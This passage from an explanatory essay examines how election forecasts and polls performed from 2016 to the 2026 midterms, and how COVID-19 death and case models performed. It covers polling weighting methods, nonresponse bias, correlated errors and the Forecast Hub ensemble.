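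Biden won, but by less than the polls suggested. In *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, Gelman and Morris (2020) found that their state forecasts had missed by about 2.5 points on average, mostly in the same direction. Most results still fell inside the 95% ranges, but they attributed this to luck, since a slightly worse night for Biden would have pushed many states outside together. They could have forecast the states about as well by adding 2 points to Clinton's share in each. They also noted that widening their ranges to account for shared error allowed for biased polls but did not remove the bias.

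### Showing the odds

Many readers in 2016 took 71% to mean a comfortable win. Wang thought they were reading win probabilities as shares of the vote, and he proposed publishing the lead with its uncertainty instead, such as "two percentage points, plus or minus two percentage points". For 2020 FiveThirtyEight kept its probabilities but added graphics, including a grid of small maps and a set of 100 dots, each standing for one possible result. Its designers had noticed that people who studied the 2016 forecast closely thought it was accurate, while those who saw only the headline number thought the site had got it wrong.

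Gelman and colleagues showed why a forecast's exact win probability deserves little attention. Suppose Biden's expected share of the two-party vote is 54%, he needs 51.7% to win the Electoral College, and the typical error is 2 points. His chance of winning is 87%. If his expected share falls by half a point, less than any poll can reliably detect, his chance falls to 82%. If his expected share stays at 54% but the typical error is 3 points, his chance is about ten points lower than 87%. Better graphics may not solve this, since in one experiment fewer than 20% of people worked out how to read an animated display designed to make probabilities clear.

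In 2024 the final forecasts were close to even, which many readers mistook for a prediction that the result would be close. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) explains that modellers expected a sizeable polling error at least half the time, but did not know which side it would favour. Trump won all seven of the most contested states. As in the three-state example, shared error makes a sweep quite likely even when neither side is favoured.

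### The 2026 midterms

By 2026, fat tails and correlated errors had become a normal part of election models. In their forecast *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King (2026) use t-distributed errors and correlations between races, draw on every congressional election since 1946 and publish the forecast's calibration record. Morris, who had since founded the site FiftyPlusOne, simulated the House and the Senate together. In August, Morris (2026) wrote in *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic* that Democrats had an 85% chance of winning the House, a 55% chance of winning the Senate and just over a 50% chance of winning both. If the results in the two chambers were independent, the chance of both would be 0.85 × 0.55, or 47%.

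The final forecasts agreed about the House more than about the Senate:

| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (betting market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (betting market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | about 50% |
| VoteHub | 89% | 68% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 65% |

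Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that they took between 255 and 260 House seats, well above the 218 needed for a majority. Morris ranked his own model first on the House because it had given the winners the highest probability. But when forecasters are ranked this way on a single event, the most confident one on the winning side always comes first. If Clinton had won in 2016, Wang, who gave her a 99% chance, would have ranked above Silver, who gave her 71%.

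Democrats won the Senate 56 to 44, a result further from what forecasters expected. Stevenson (2026), in *Final Polls Reveal Democrats' Chances of Flipping the Senate*, reported average projections of 53 Democratic seats from Silver Bulletin and 52 from Decision Desk HQ. Three days before the vote, Call the Map's *Senate forecast* (2026) gave Democrats an 80% chance of winning between 46 and 56 seats. The result was at the top of that range, so by this model it was roughly a one-in-ten outcome. Democrats beat the projections by winning all six seats that the *Cook Political Report* had rated as toss-ups (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). If those races had been independent coin tosses, one party or the other would win all six only once in 32 elections.

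Democrats won slightly more House seats than at least one published range allowed for. In August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) projected a median of 230 Democratic seats and a range of 211 to 253. Polls moved towards the Democrats in the autumn, so the August range is not a test of the final forecast. But a range published three months early should allow for such movement, and this one was too narrow at the top, although it is only a single miss.

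On election morning Morris had also calculated how many Senate seats Democrats would win if past polling errors recurred, and Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted his figures. Democrats would win 54 if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50 if they missed as in recent presidential elections. The polls understated the Democrats, who won 56 seats. A modeller who had corrected for the polls' pro-Democratic lean in 2016, 2020 and 2024 would have expected 50 seats and Republican control of the Senate.

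## How pollsters changed their methods, and the results in 2020, 2024 and 2026

In 2017 Kennedy and colleagues advised pollsters to weight by education, and many did. After the polls missed again in 2020, a growing number adopted a stronger correction, weighting respondents by party or by their vote in the last presidential election. The polls still leaned towards the Democrats in 2024, though less than before, and they leaned towards the Republicans in 2026.

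### Education weighting

Not every pollster took the advice to weight by education. Before the 2018 midterms, Keeter (2018), in *Ask the Expert*, collected replies from 13 organisations that run public polls. Rutgers University, Goucher College and the University of New Hampshire, which had overstated Clinton's lead by more than 10 points in 2016, had adopted education weights. Lee Miringoff of the Marist poll objected that the advice came from refitting old polls to a known result, and said Marist already weighted by income, which tends to rise with education. Rachel Bitecofer of Christopher Newport University in Virginia objected that the university's final poll for the state's 2017 governor's race had the Democrat, who won, 6 points ahead, and education weights would have turned that lead into a tie.

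Wisconsin was the most awkward case. Charles Franklin's Marquette University poll had always weighted by education, yet in 2016 it had Clinton ahead by 6 points in the state, which Trump won by 1.

At first the change seemed to work. In 2018 the final polls leaned towards the Democrats by an average of only 0.1 points. In 2020, 92% of the state presidential polls from the last two weeks that disclosed their adjustments accounted for education. But the average absolute error across all contests was 5.3 points, against 5.2 in 2016, and the lean towards the Democrats was 4.6 points, up from 3.1 in 2016. Education weights may have kept the 2020 polls from being worse, but they hadn't fixed the main problem.

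### What the 2020 inquiry ruled out

In October 2019, a year before the 2020 election, AAPOR appointed a new task force chaired by Josh Clinton of Vanderbilt University. In *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues examined more than 2,800 public polls and found that the polling error for the national popular vote was the largest in 40 years. Phone and online polls both leaned towards the Democrats, and polls from the last three days were no more accurate than those from the last two weeks.

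The task force could reject most of the explanations that people had offered after 2016:

| Suspected cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Late deciders | Only 4% of respondents in late state polls named neither Biden nor Trump, and voters who decided in the last week split evenly |
| No education weights | Nearly all the polls that disclosed their adjustments accounted for education |
| "Shy" Trump voters | Polls for senator and governor leaned further towards the Democrats (6.0 points) than presidential polls did |
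| Misjudging which supporters would vote | Voting records showed that Trump and Biden supporters were equally likely to vote after saying they would |
| Too many early voters | The share of respondents planning to vote on election day closely matched the share of votes cast that day |

The remaining explanation was nonresponse. If too few Republicans answered, a pollster could correct for that by counting each of them more heavily. The error is harder to fix if the Republicans who answered were unlike those who didn't. Suppose Republicans make up half of all voters and 95% of them back Trump, but only 91% of those who answer polls do. Even with the right share of Republicans, a poll would show Trump leading among them by 82 points instead of 90. Because Republicans are half of voters, that 8-point gap would add 4 points to the error in the overall margin, about the size of the miss in 2020.

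Trump had told supporters that the polls were fake, so it's plausible that his keenest voters refused to take part. Clinton and colleagues found some support for this when they reweighted the polls to match the actual result. To do so, they had to assume that the 2016 voters in the polls had favoured Trump by far more than the electorate did that year, so weighting to the true 2016 result would not have fully corrected the polls. But they could not tell whether the polls had missed loyal Trump voters or whether the mix of 2016 voters who voted again in 2020 had changed. New voters were another possible source of error. To settle this, the task force would have needed to know how people who don't answer polls had voted.

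### Weighting by past vote

Pollsters could still use weighting by past vote to correct the part of the problem they could measure. They ask people whom they voted for in the last election, then give some respondents more weight and others less until the sample's past vote matches the official result.

Suppose the Republican won the last election by 51% to 49%. A pollster interviews 1,000 people who voted in it, and 540 say they chose the Democrat and 460 the Republican. In each group, 95% will stick with their party. The raw poll has the Democrat ahead by 536 to 464, a lead of 7.2 points. The pollster now counts each past Democratic voter as 0.91 of a person (49% divided by 54%) and each past Republican voter as 1.11 (51% divided by 46%). The Democrat's total falls to 491 and the Republican leads by 1.8 points. In general,

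change in the Democratic lead = (target share of past Democratic voters − their share of the sample) × (Democratic lead among them − Democratic lead among past Republican voters).

Here that is −0.05 × (90 + 90) = −9 points. The same formula describes education weighting, except that the second bracket was 30 points in the earlier example and is 180 points here. Weighting by past vote is therefore a far more powerful correction, but an error of one percentage point in its target moves the lead by 1.8 points, compared with 0.3 for education.

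People's memories are one source of such mistakes. Suppose the last election was a tie and a perfect sample contains 500 past voters for each party, all of whom will vote the same way again. If 20 of the Democrats say they voted Republican, the recalled vote is 480 to 520. The pollster weights each group to 500, but the recalled Republican group still includes the 20 people who will vote Democratic. The poll now has the Democrat 3.8 points ahead in a tied race. If disappointed Republicans misreport their vote instead, the error favors the Republican.

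A pollster with a standing panel can avoid much of this. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that immediately after the election, Pew asks most of its panel of about 10,000 adults how they voted, then checks official records to see which of them voted.

Weighting by party works the same way, but no official count of Democrats and Republicans exists, so pollsters take their targets from other surveys. According to Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026), the choice of target affects a poll's result, and the poll that G. Elliott Morris runs with the firm Verasight uses the 2024 election result together with a three-year average of Pew's figures on party identification.

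The correction can also go wrong when the electorate changes. The official result describes the people who voted last time, but some of them will stay at home and other people will vote for the first time. If the pollster applies that result to the people expected to vote next time, the poll will be wrong whenever one side's supporters turn out in greater numbers than before.

Pew had weighted its panel by party since 2014 but added past vote only in June 2025, after its polls had underestimated Trump again. In *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations* (Kennedy and Keeter, 2026), Pew acknowledges that it had itself made many of the arguments against political weighting. Response rates have since collapsed, and supporters of the two parties now differ more in their willingness to answer. Before 2016, the errors from non-response changed direction from one election to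 the next, so a fixed correction was as likely to hurt as to help. Pew now supports past-vote weighting because Republicans were underrepresented in polls in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and it says it may drop the adjustment if that pattern breaks.

### Less scatter and a smaller lean in 2024

Kennedy and Keeter report in *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (2026) that almost 70% of national polls in 2024 used some form of political weighting. The polls did better that year. In AAPOR's next review, *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues found that 611 late polls had an average absolute error of 3.3 points, and that state presidential polls were the most accurate since 1944.

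| Election | Average absolute error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 towards Democrats |
| 2018 (midterm) | | 0.1 towards Democrats |
| 2020 | 5.3 | 4.6 towards Democrats |
| 2022 (midterm) | | 0.6 towards Republicans |
| 2024 | 3.3 | 2.7 towards Democrats |

The absolute error was 1.9 points smaller in 2024 than in 2016, but the lean was only 0.4 points smaller, so most of the gain came from polls scattering less around their average. The improvement on 2020 is more impressive because the lean fell by 1.9 points, but 2020 was an unusually bad year, and polls in the next election were likely to be more accurate anyway.

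The swing-state polls of 2024 varied so little that some observers suspected pollsters of herding, which means adjusting or holding back results that look out of line with everyone else's. In a tied race, the leads in random samples of 1,000 people should have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the swing-state leads were closer together than that might suggest. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding and found no evidence of it. They thought the polls were more likely to be close together because so many firms now weighted by political variables.

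A small calculation supports them. If a pollster fixes the shares of past Democratic and past Republican voters at 50% each, the result can vary only because samples contain different numbers of people who switch sides. If 95% of each group stays loyal, the variation in the lead drops from 3.2 points to about 1.4, without any pollster copying another. But the resulting polls all depend on the same assumption about the electorate, so they share any error in it.

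Turnout in 2024 rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden. Most surveys assumed that voters would be spread across counties much as in 2020, which explains a moderate share of the remaining lean. Pasek and colleagues also found that polls had too few Republicans from Republican areas, overstated Hispanic support for Harris, and underestimated how many people who had not voted in 2020 would vote in 2024. They calculated that using past vote ideally could have cut the error considerably, but pollsters would have needed to know who would turn out. Hardly any other choice of method made much difference.

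### Why a bigger sample doesn't help

Some of the lean comes from who answers, and interviewing more people does not remove it. Suppose the electorate is evenly divided, but 11 in every 1,000 Harris voters answer a poll and only 10 in every 1,000 Trump voters do. Harris will have 52.4% of the sample and a 4.8-point lead, whether the pollster interviews 1,000 people or 100,000.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, by Jay Chooi of Harvard, measures this effect in the Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 adults around the 2024 election. Chooi uses a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

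error in a candidate's share = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of voters who answer, and σ, the standard deviation of support for the candidate, is about 0.5 in a close race. ρ is the correlation across all voters between answering the survey and supporting the candidate. Statisticians call it the data defect correlation, and it is zero on average in a random sample. In the example above, f is 0.0105 and ρ is only 0.0049, which would be too small to notice in most settings. The error is 0.0049 × 9.7 × 0.5, or 2.4 points on Harris's share and twice that on the lead.

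It is easier to see how bad this is by asking how small a random sample would do equally well. A random sample of m people has a typical error of about σ/√m. Setting that equal to the error in the formula gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

In Texas, 4,222 people took part in the study and 11.4 million voted, so f is 0.00037. The average ρ for Trump across the states was −0.0044, which makes m 19, so the Texas sample was only as accurate as 19 random interviews. The margin of error for 19 random interviews is more than 20 points, compared with the 1.5 points a pollster would normally report for 4,222. Wyoming's 88 respondents were equivalent to 17 random interviews, so Texas gained almost no accuracy from having 48 times as many respondents. Every state's sample was equivalent to between 12 and 22 random interviews.

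These figures are for the study's raw sample, which YouGov had matched to the adult population by characteristics such as race and sex but had not yet weighted. They also include people who did not vote, so they exaggerate the errors in published polls. Weighting the sample removed most of the bias, but the researchers used the 2024 result to weight it.

Chooi then took the average ρ from 2016 and subtracted the bias it implied from the 2024 figures, a correction that a pollster could have made before the election. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because non-response in 2024 resembled non-response in 2016, and Chooi warns that it may not work as well in future.

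### How far off the 2026 polls were

After polls overstated Democrats in three presidential elections, many people thought they knew which way the polls would miss next. In August 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini published a chart showing that August polls of Senate races had overstated Democrats by about 6 points over the previous four election cycles. Morris (2026), in *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?*, replied that this average combined two presidential years, when polls leaned heavily toward Democrats, with two midterms, when they did much better. Some of the August gap in presidential years also came from voters moving right during the autumn, which isn't a polling error.

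In November 2026 the polls underestimated Democrats rather than Republicans. According to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026), the final polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, against a projected result of about 14. Across the House vote and the individual races for senator, representative and governor, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points. The miss was 3.2 or 3.3 points for each office, and Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

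Some of the largest errors were in the most closely watched states. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared polling averages with the count on the day after the vote. In the U.S. Senate race in Texas, the Democrat James Talarico led by 2.6 points in the polls and 12.1 in the count. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff led by 8.6 points in the polls and 18 in the count. The averages had the wrong candidate ahead for governor of Texas and for the Senate in South Carolina, both of which Democrats won.

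Pew's own analysis is more favorable to the polls. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, examined 27 races for senator and governor and concluded that the polls had captured the direction of the election but understated the Democrats' advantage. They had shown the country's dark mood, the wide gap in enthusiasm between the parties, and enough possible Senate gains for a Democratic majority. According to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), a news report on the first version of the analysis, Democrats beat their polls by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races, and by about 4 points on average.

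On that view the polls did well, since they pointed to Democrats winning both chambers, and Democrats did. That is fair, but the test was easy to pass because Democrats were so far ahead that the polls could be wrong by several points and still point to the right winner. Similarly, a lean towards the Republicans had not harmed the forecasts in 2012. Had the polls missed by the same amount in the other direction, they would have pointed to the wrong winner in a number of Senate races.

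The size of the error also varied by pollster. When Stevenson ranked five pollsters on the six toss-up Senate races, the *New York Times*/Siena poll had an average absolute error of 2.1 points and AtlasIntel, a Brazilian firm, 2.4. Emerson, which polled only four of the six, had an error of 7.2. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. In 2020 polls had erred in the same direction whatever their sampling or interviewing method, so it is encouraging that some pollsters largely avoided the error this time. But with so few races, luck may account for part of the difference.

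### Larger or smaller than in 2016?

Within a day of the 2026 midterms, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that polls had underestimated Democrats by more than they had underestimated Republicans in 2016 or 2024. A week later, *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) called the miss "smaller than many people are claiming". Both claims are defensible because they rely on different measures.

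| Measure | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National vote, polls against result | About 1 point towards Democrats | 4 to 5 points towards Republicans |
| Average lean across races | 3.1 points towards Democrats | 3.5 to 4 points towards Republicans |
| Rank in Morris's data since 1998 | In the top three | Fourth |

Rothschild compared a final polling average of 8.9 points with an expected Democratic win of about 13 points in the national House vote. The national polls of 2016 were good, so by this measure the 2026 polls were clearly worse. The two years aren't quite comparable, since the 2016 figure is for a presidential race between two named candidates and the 2026 figure is for party preference.

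Across individual races, 2016 and 2026 look much more alike. The 3.1 points for 2016 is AAPOR's average for single polls in the last two weeks, while the 3.5 for 2026 comes from Morris's polling averages over the last three weeks, so the 0.4-point difference means little. In Morris's data, 2026 was a bad year but not a historic one. The miss was larger than the 2.8 points typical since 1998, but smaller than those in 2020, 1998 and 2016.

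The 5.2-point absolute error that AAPOR reported for 2016 is not comparable with the 3.5-point figure. AAPOR's figure is the average miss of individual polls, which includes sampling error that a polling average mostly removes, so the two numbers would differ even if the polls had been equally good in both years.

### Competing explanations for 2026

The simplest theory is that pollsters over-corrected. They had spent ten years looking for missing Trump voters, and most had adopted weights that made their samples more Republican. Rothschild raised this possibility the day after the election, and noted that the *Washington Post* had warned in October that polls calibrated to the 2024 electorate would underestimate Democrats if Trump's voters stayed at home. Morris had given a similar warning in September about how pollsters were adjusting their samples to be politically representative.

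Pew's experience suggests that weighting by past vote could not have done so much damage on its own. When Pew added past vote to its weighting in 2025, its estimates moved by less than half a point on average, and 182 of 184 moved by a point or less. But Pew's panel was already weighted by party, and its other survey has an unusually high response rate, so a cheaper poll's estimates may have moved much more.

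After the election, Morris put most of the blame on likely-voter models, which pollsters use to estimate who will turn out. Some pollsters ask people how certain they are to vote, while others give each person a probability based on official records of which past elections they voted in. Suppose a state has 600 regular voters, split evenly between the parties, and 400 people who seldom vote, also split evenly. A model based on voting history gives everyone in the second group a 30% chance of voting, so it predicts 60 Democratic and 60 Republican votes from that group and a tied election. If 45% of the Democrats and 15% of the Republicans in the group vote instead, it supplies 90 Democratic votes and 30 Republican ones. Total turnout matches the forecast, but the Democrats win by 8 points. The model can't predict this difference because the Democrats and Republicans in the group have the same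 voting records.

To test whether the polls had reached the right people, Morris used his own surveys of all adults, which he weights to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had favoured Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. The margin was about 5 points in the Voter Poll, a survey of people who actually voted. In September and October, Morris's definite voters favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Among them, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters backed Democrats, close to the 7% in the Voter Poll.

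If Democrats had been refusing to answer polls, they should have been missing from these figures, and they weren't. Keeter also reports that Democratic supporters were more willing than Republicans to take pre-election surveys. Both findings count against the third theory, non-response, at least in its simple form, in which Democrats were missing from polls as Republicans were in 2020. Morris concedes that the test would miss a subtler form, for example if Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were less likely to take surveys. The test also rests mainly on data from one pollster, who has an interest in the outcome because he weights by past vote, a practice Morris and Nir defend.

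The over-correction theory and the turnout theory have more in common than their supporters' dispute suggests. In the Voter Poll, Harris's voters backed Democrats by 97% to 2% and Trump's voters backed Republicans by 91% to 7%. An electorate that had chosen Trump by 1.5 points would therefore favour Democrats by about 4 points, and one that had chosen Harris by 5 would favour them by about 10. (Most of the rest of the Democrats' 14-point lead came from people who had not voted in 2024, who chose Democrats by 71% to 25%.) A pollster who expected the 2024 voters to turn out again in the same proportions would have understated the Democrats' lead by about 6 points, even with honest answers from a perfect sample.

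The effect of that assumption depends on where in the process the pollster makes it. Weighting all adults to the 2024 result describes only what they did in 2024, so the poll can still show one side more eager to vote next time. Weighting the expected voters to that result, or predicting turnout from past voting, removes a difference in enthusiasm that the poll may have measured correctly. Morris's evidence can therefore support past-vote weighting and still explain how pollsters who relied too heavily on 2024 went wrong.

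Pollsters missed a surge in Trump's strongest counties in 2024 and a Democratic surge in 2026 because they assumed that the next electorate would resemble the last one. Those who expected to underestimate Republicans again in 2026 were relying on three presidential elections, all with Trump on the ballot, which he was not in 2026. The previous two midterms were a better comparison. The polls' average leans in those years were 0.1 and 0.6 points, which gave no reason to expect either a large miss towards the Democrats or a 3.5-point miss towards the Republicans.

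## COVID-19 case and death forecasts

In March 2020 epidemic modellers could learn from only one COVID-19 outbreak that had risen, peaked and died away, the one in Wuhan, China. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, used that outbreak to forecast deaths and hospital demand in every US state, and the White House cited the results at press conferences. Less than six weeks later, with deaths about to overtake the forecast, IHME replaced the method.

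### A curve from the places that peaked first

Most epidemic models divide a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered, and calculate how quickly they move from one group to the next. On the assumption that everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, such models implied millions of US deaths. IHME's team objected that people do change their behaviour, as Wuhan's lockdown had shown. They left transmission out and fitted a curve directly to the death counts. Their April paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), describes total deaths per head in each place with an S-shaped function:

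D(t) = (p/2) × (1 + erf(α(t − β))).

Here t is the number of days since deaths passed a small threshold, p is the final death toll, β is the day of the peak and α controls how fast deaths rise. The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 and crosses zero at the peak. Daily deaths, the slope of D, therefore follow a bell curve. They fall as fast as they rose, and half of all deaths come before the peak.

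Data from a state where deaths are still rising give little information about when they will peak, so IHME used places already past their peak to estimate how the peak date depended on when social distancing began. The first version of its model, in late March, relied on Wuhan alone. By mid-April the team had 13 places: Wuhan, six regions of Italy, four of Spain and two counties in the Seattle area. IHME also assumed that every state would close schools and businesses and tell people to stay at home within three weeks, and keep those measures in force.

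Those 13 places were a biased reference class for IHME because they had all brought their outbreaks under control quickly enough to be past their peak by mid-April. Places with longer epidemics could not yet be included. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) raised this objection that April in *Caution Warranted*, and pointed out that China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths. They also warned that real epidemics depart from a bell curve, for example when a second wave follows the easing of restrictions.

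| Date in 2020 | Method | Forecast of US deaths by about the end of July | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Curve, with peak timing from Wuhan | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| April | Curve, with peak timing from 13 places | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 |
| 4 May | Curve combined with a transmission model | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |

The US death count passed 150,000 in the last days of July. That is inside IHME's March range but above its April one, although IHME had far more data by April. The 12 places added since March had all peaked early too, so the new data had the same bias.

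The shape of the curve made the forecasts worse. The April paper put the peak of US deaths at 15 April, and a symmetrical curve would place only about half of the 60,308 forecast deaths, some 30,000, after that date. By then IHME was using a more flexible mixture of 13 bell curves, with peaks two days apart, for places with plenty of data, but any such mixture still drops to nearly zero within weeks. US deaths fell much more slowly. At the start of May IHME was forecasting 72,433 deaths by 4 August, according to GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*, although more than 68,000 people had already died.

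IHME's ranges for individual days were also far too narrow. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, checked its forecasts of the next day's deaths in each state. On the first four days, 73%, 67%, 76% and 51% of states fell outside the 95% range, when about 5% should have. The misses changed direction from one day to the next. On 30 March, 47% of states had fewer deaths than the bottom of the range and 26% had more than the top. A day later, 16% were below and 51% above. Some of this is noise in how states report deaths, but forecasters who know the data are noisy should give wider ranges. IHME did widen its ranges in April, and between 74% and 100% of next-day outcomes then fell inside them, though its central forecasts were no more accurate than before.

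On 4 May IHME (2020) announced a new model that combined the curve with a simulation of how the disease spreads. The model accounted for mobility, testing, temperature and population density, and could predict a resurgence if states relaxed their rules. The forecast of US deaths nearly doubled overnight. About a week later IHME raised it again, to 147,040, according to SABC News' *Researchers revise US COVID-19 death forecast upward again*.

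At first the new version's short-term ranges were no better. Marchant and colleagues found that deaths on 2 May fell within the predicted range in only 45% of states, and this time most of the misses were overestimates. Longer-range projections improved. That October, *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, 2020) projected about 511,000 US deaths by the end of February 2021, with a range of roughly 470,000 to 578,000, if states brought back restrictions whenever deaths passed a set level. The count passed 500,000 in late February.

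*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends the original IHME model by arguing that it was never a forecast. According to the paper, IHME was calculating what would happen if every state adopted and kept strict social distancing, and the public failed to see how bad even that case looked. IHME did state those conditions, but it also told hospitals that they needed forecasts of "the most likely trajectory" and offered its figures as such, so it is fair to score them as forecasts. The most important assumption, that US deaths would fall as they had in Wuhan, was part of the model and not a condition that readers could check.

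*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four early models of daily deaths in New York State, including IHME's, and found that only 10.2% of their predictions came within 10% of the actual count.

### The Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Anyone with a model could submit weekly forecasts in the Hub's format. Teams had to forecast the next four weeks for every state and for the country, and give a set of quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. By May 2022 the Hub had collected 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

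The common format let the organisers combine the forecasts into an ensemble. For most of the pandemic they took the median across teams at each quantile, so one extreme forecast couldn't distort the result. For example, if seven teams put the top of their 95% range for next week's deaths at 900, 950, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,500 and 4,000, the top of the ensemble's range would be 1,100.

The organisers also built a baseline that repeats last week's number for each of the next four weeks and bases its uncertainty range on the size of past week-to-week changes. A model that can't beat this baseline is no more useful than the latest figure.

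The Hub's main score rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses heavily. For a 95% range from l to u, the penalty is

(u − l) + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

Suppose one team's 95% range for deaths is 900 to 1,100 and another's is 700 to 1,300. Each team's penalty is the width of its range plus 40 times the distance by which the actual count falls outside it. If 1,000 people die, the first team's penalty is 200 and the second's is 600. If 1,250 die, the first team's penalty rises to 200 + 40 × 150 = 6,200, while the second's is still 600. The multiplier is 2 divided by the stated chance that the count falls outside the range, which for a 95% range is 2/0.05 = 40. The weighted interval score combines the penalties for several ranges with the error of the central forecast. As with the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

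Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen beat the baseline. The ensemble did best, with 39% less error than the baseline, and 90% of outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges. It was rarely the most accurate model for any one state and week, but it was the only one that beat the baseline in every state and territory. IHME's later model had 21% less error than the baseline, but only 59% of outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges, compared with 31% for the worst model.

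Accuracy fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Errors four weeks ahead were about 76% larger than errors one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had errors 2.9 to 4 times as large as their one-week errors. For most models, the share of outcomes inside the 95% ranges changed little between one and four weeks, so teams were widening their ranges roughly in line with their errors. Beyond four weeks, the share tended to hold steady or fall, mainly because teams underestimated how much deaths might rise.

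The Hub's case forecasts did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. At state level, only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline. No team's 50% ranges contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. Forecasts were also less reliable four weeks ahead than one, and less accurate for small counties than for large ones, although local officials had the most use for them.

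Another evaluation, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of case models failed to beat an assumption of no change, and that ensembles were no better than other approaches. It scored only the central forecasts, by percentage error. The weighted interval score also takes the forecast ranges into account, and much of the ensemble's advantage came from ranges that better reflected the uncertainty.

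### Why the models missed the same surges

Case forecasts were least reliable as new waves grew, when they would have been most useful. As the winter wave began in November 2020, fewer than half of the states' case counts fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges, even one week ahead. The same happened as Delta spread in 2021 and with Omicron in December 2021. In the last ensemble forecasts the CDC posted, most states' counts fell outside the ranges at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

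The teams' errors were correlated. Most teams forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling, and death forecasts showed a milder form of the same pattern. An average over the whole pandemic can hide this because the underestimates and overestimates cancel out. Sorting the errors by phase, as Lopez and colleagues did, reveals it. Combining models did not remove the error because the models shared it, just as averaging polls did not remove their shared lean in 2016.

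The models shared this error mainly because cases have no early signal as good as the one for deaths. People who die of COVID-19 usually test positive weeks earlier, so modellers can use case counts to anticipate a rise in deaths. Lopez and colleagues report that internet searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts only modestly, and that wastewater sampling gave mixed results. Most models, whatever their design, had to work from the same recent case counts.

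Few teams tried to predict changes in behaviour. Only 3 of the 26 case models and 7 of the 28 death models assumed that social distancing would change during the forecast period. The rest in effect assumed that the next month would be like the last few weeks, which stopped being true for all of them at once when new variants spread.

Errors in the growth rate also compound. Suppose cases are growing by 50% a week and a team forecasts 20%. After one week the true count is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times the forecast. After four weeks it is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4 times. A range wide enough for next week can therefore be far too narrow for next month.

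Taking the median probably added to the problem. It protects the ensemble from bad models in ordinary weeks, but it also removes warnings from a minority of teams. In the seven-team example, the team that gave 4,000 as the top of its range may have been the only one to allow for a surge, and the median leaves out its figure.

The baseline always predicted no change, yet it beat many teams during surges because its prediction ranges were wider. The teams' overconfidence made their misses worse, and they could have corrected it, unlike the lack of an early signal.

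Cramer and colleagues note that judging the models only on turning points would favour a model that predicts a dramatic change every week and is usually wrong.

### What experts and laypeople expected

People who forecast without a formal model also underestimated the pandemic. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople in April 2020 to predict the toll by the end of that year. For each question, participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

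| | Experts | Laypeople with high numeracy | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 (median guess) | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections in 2020 (median guess) | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 people infected in the UK (median guess) | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
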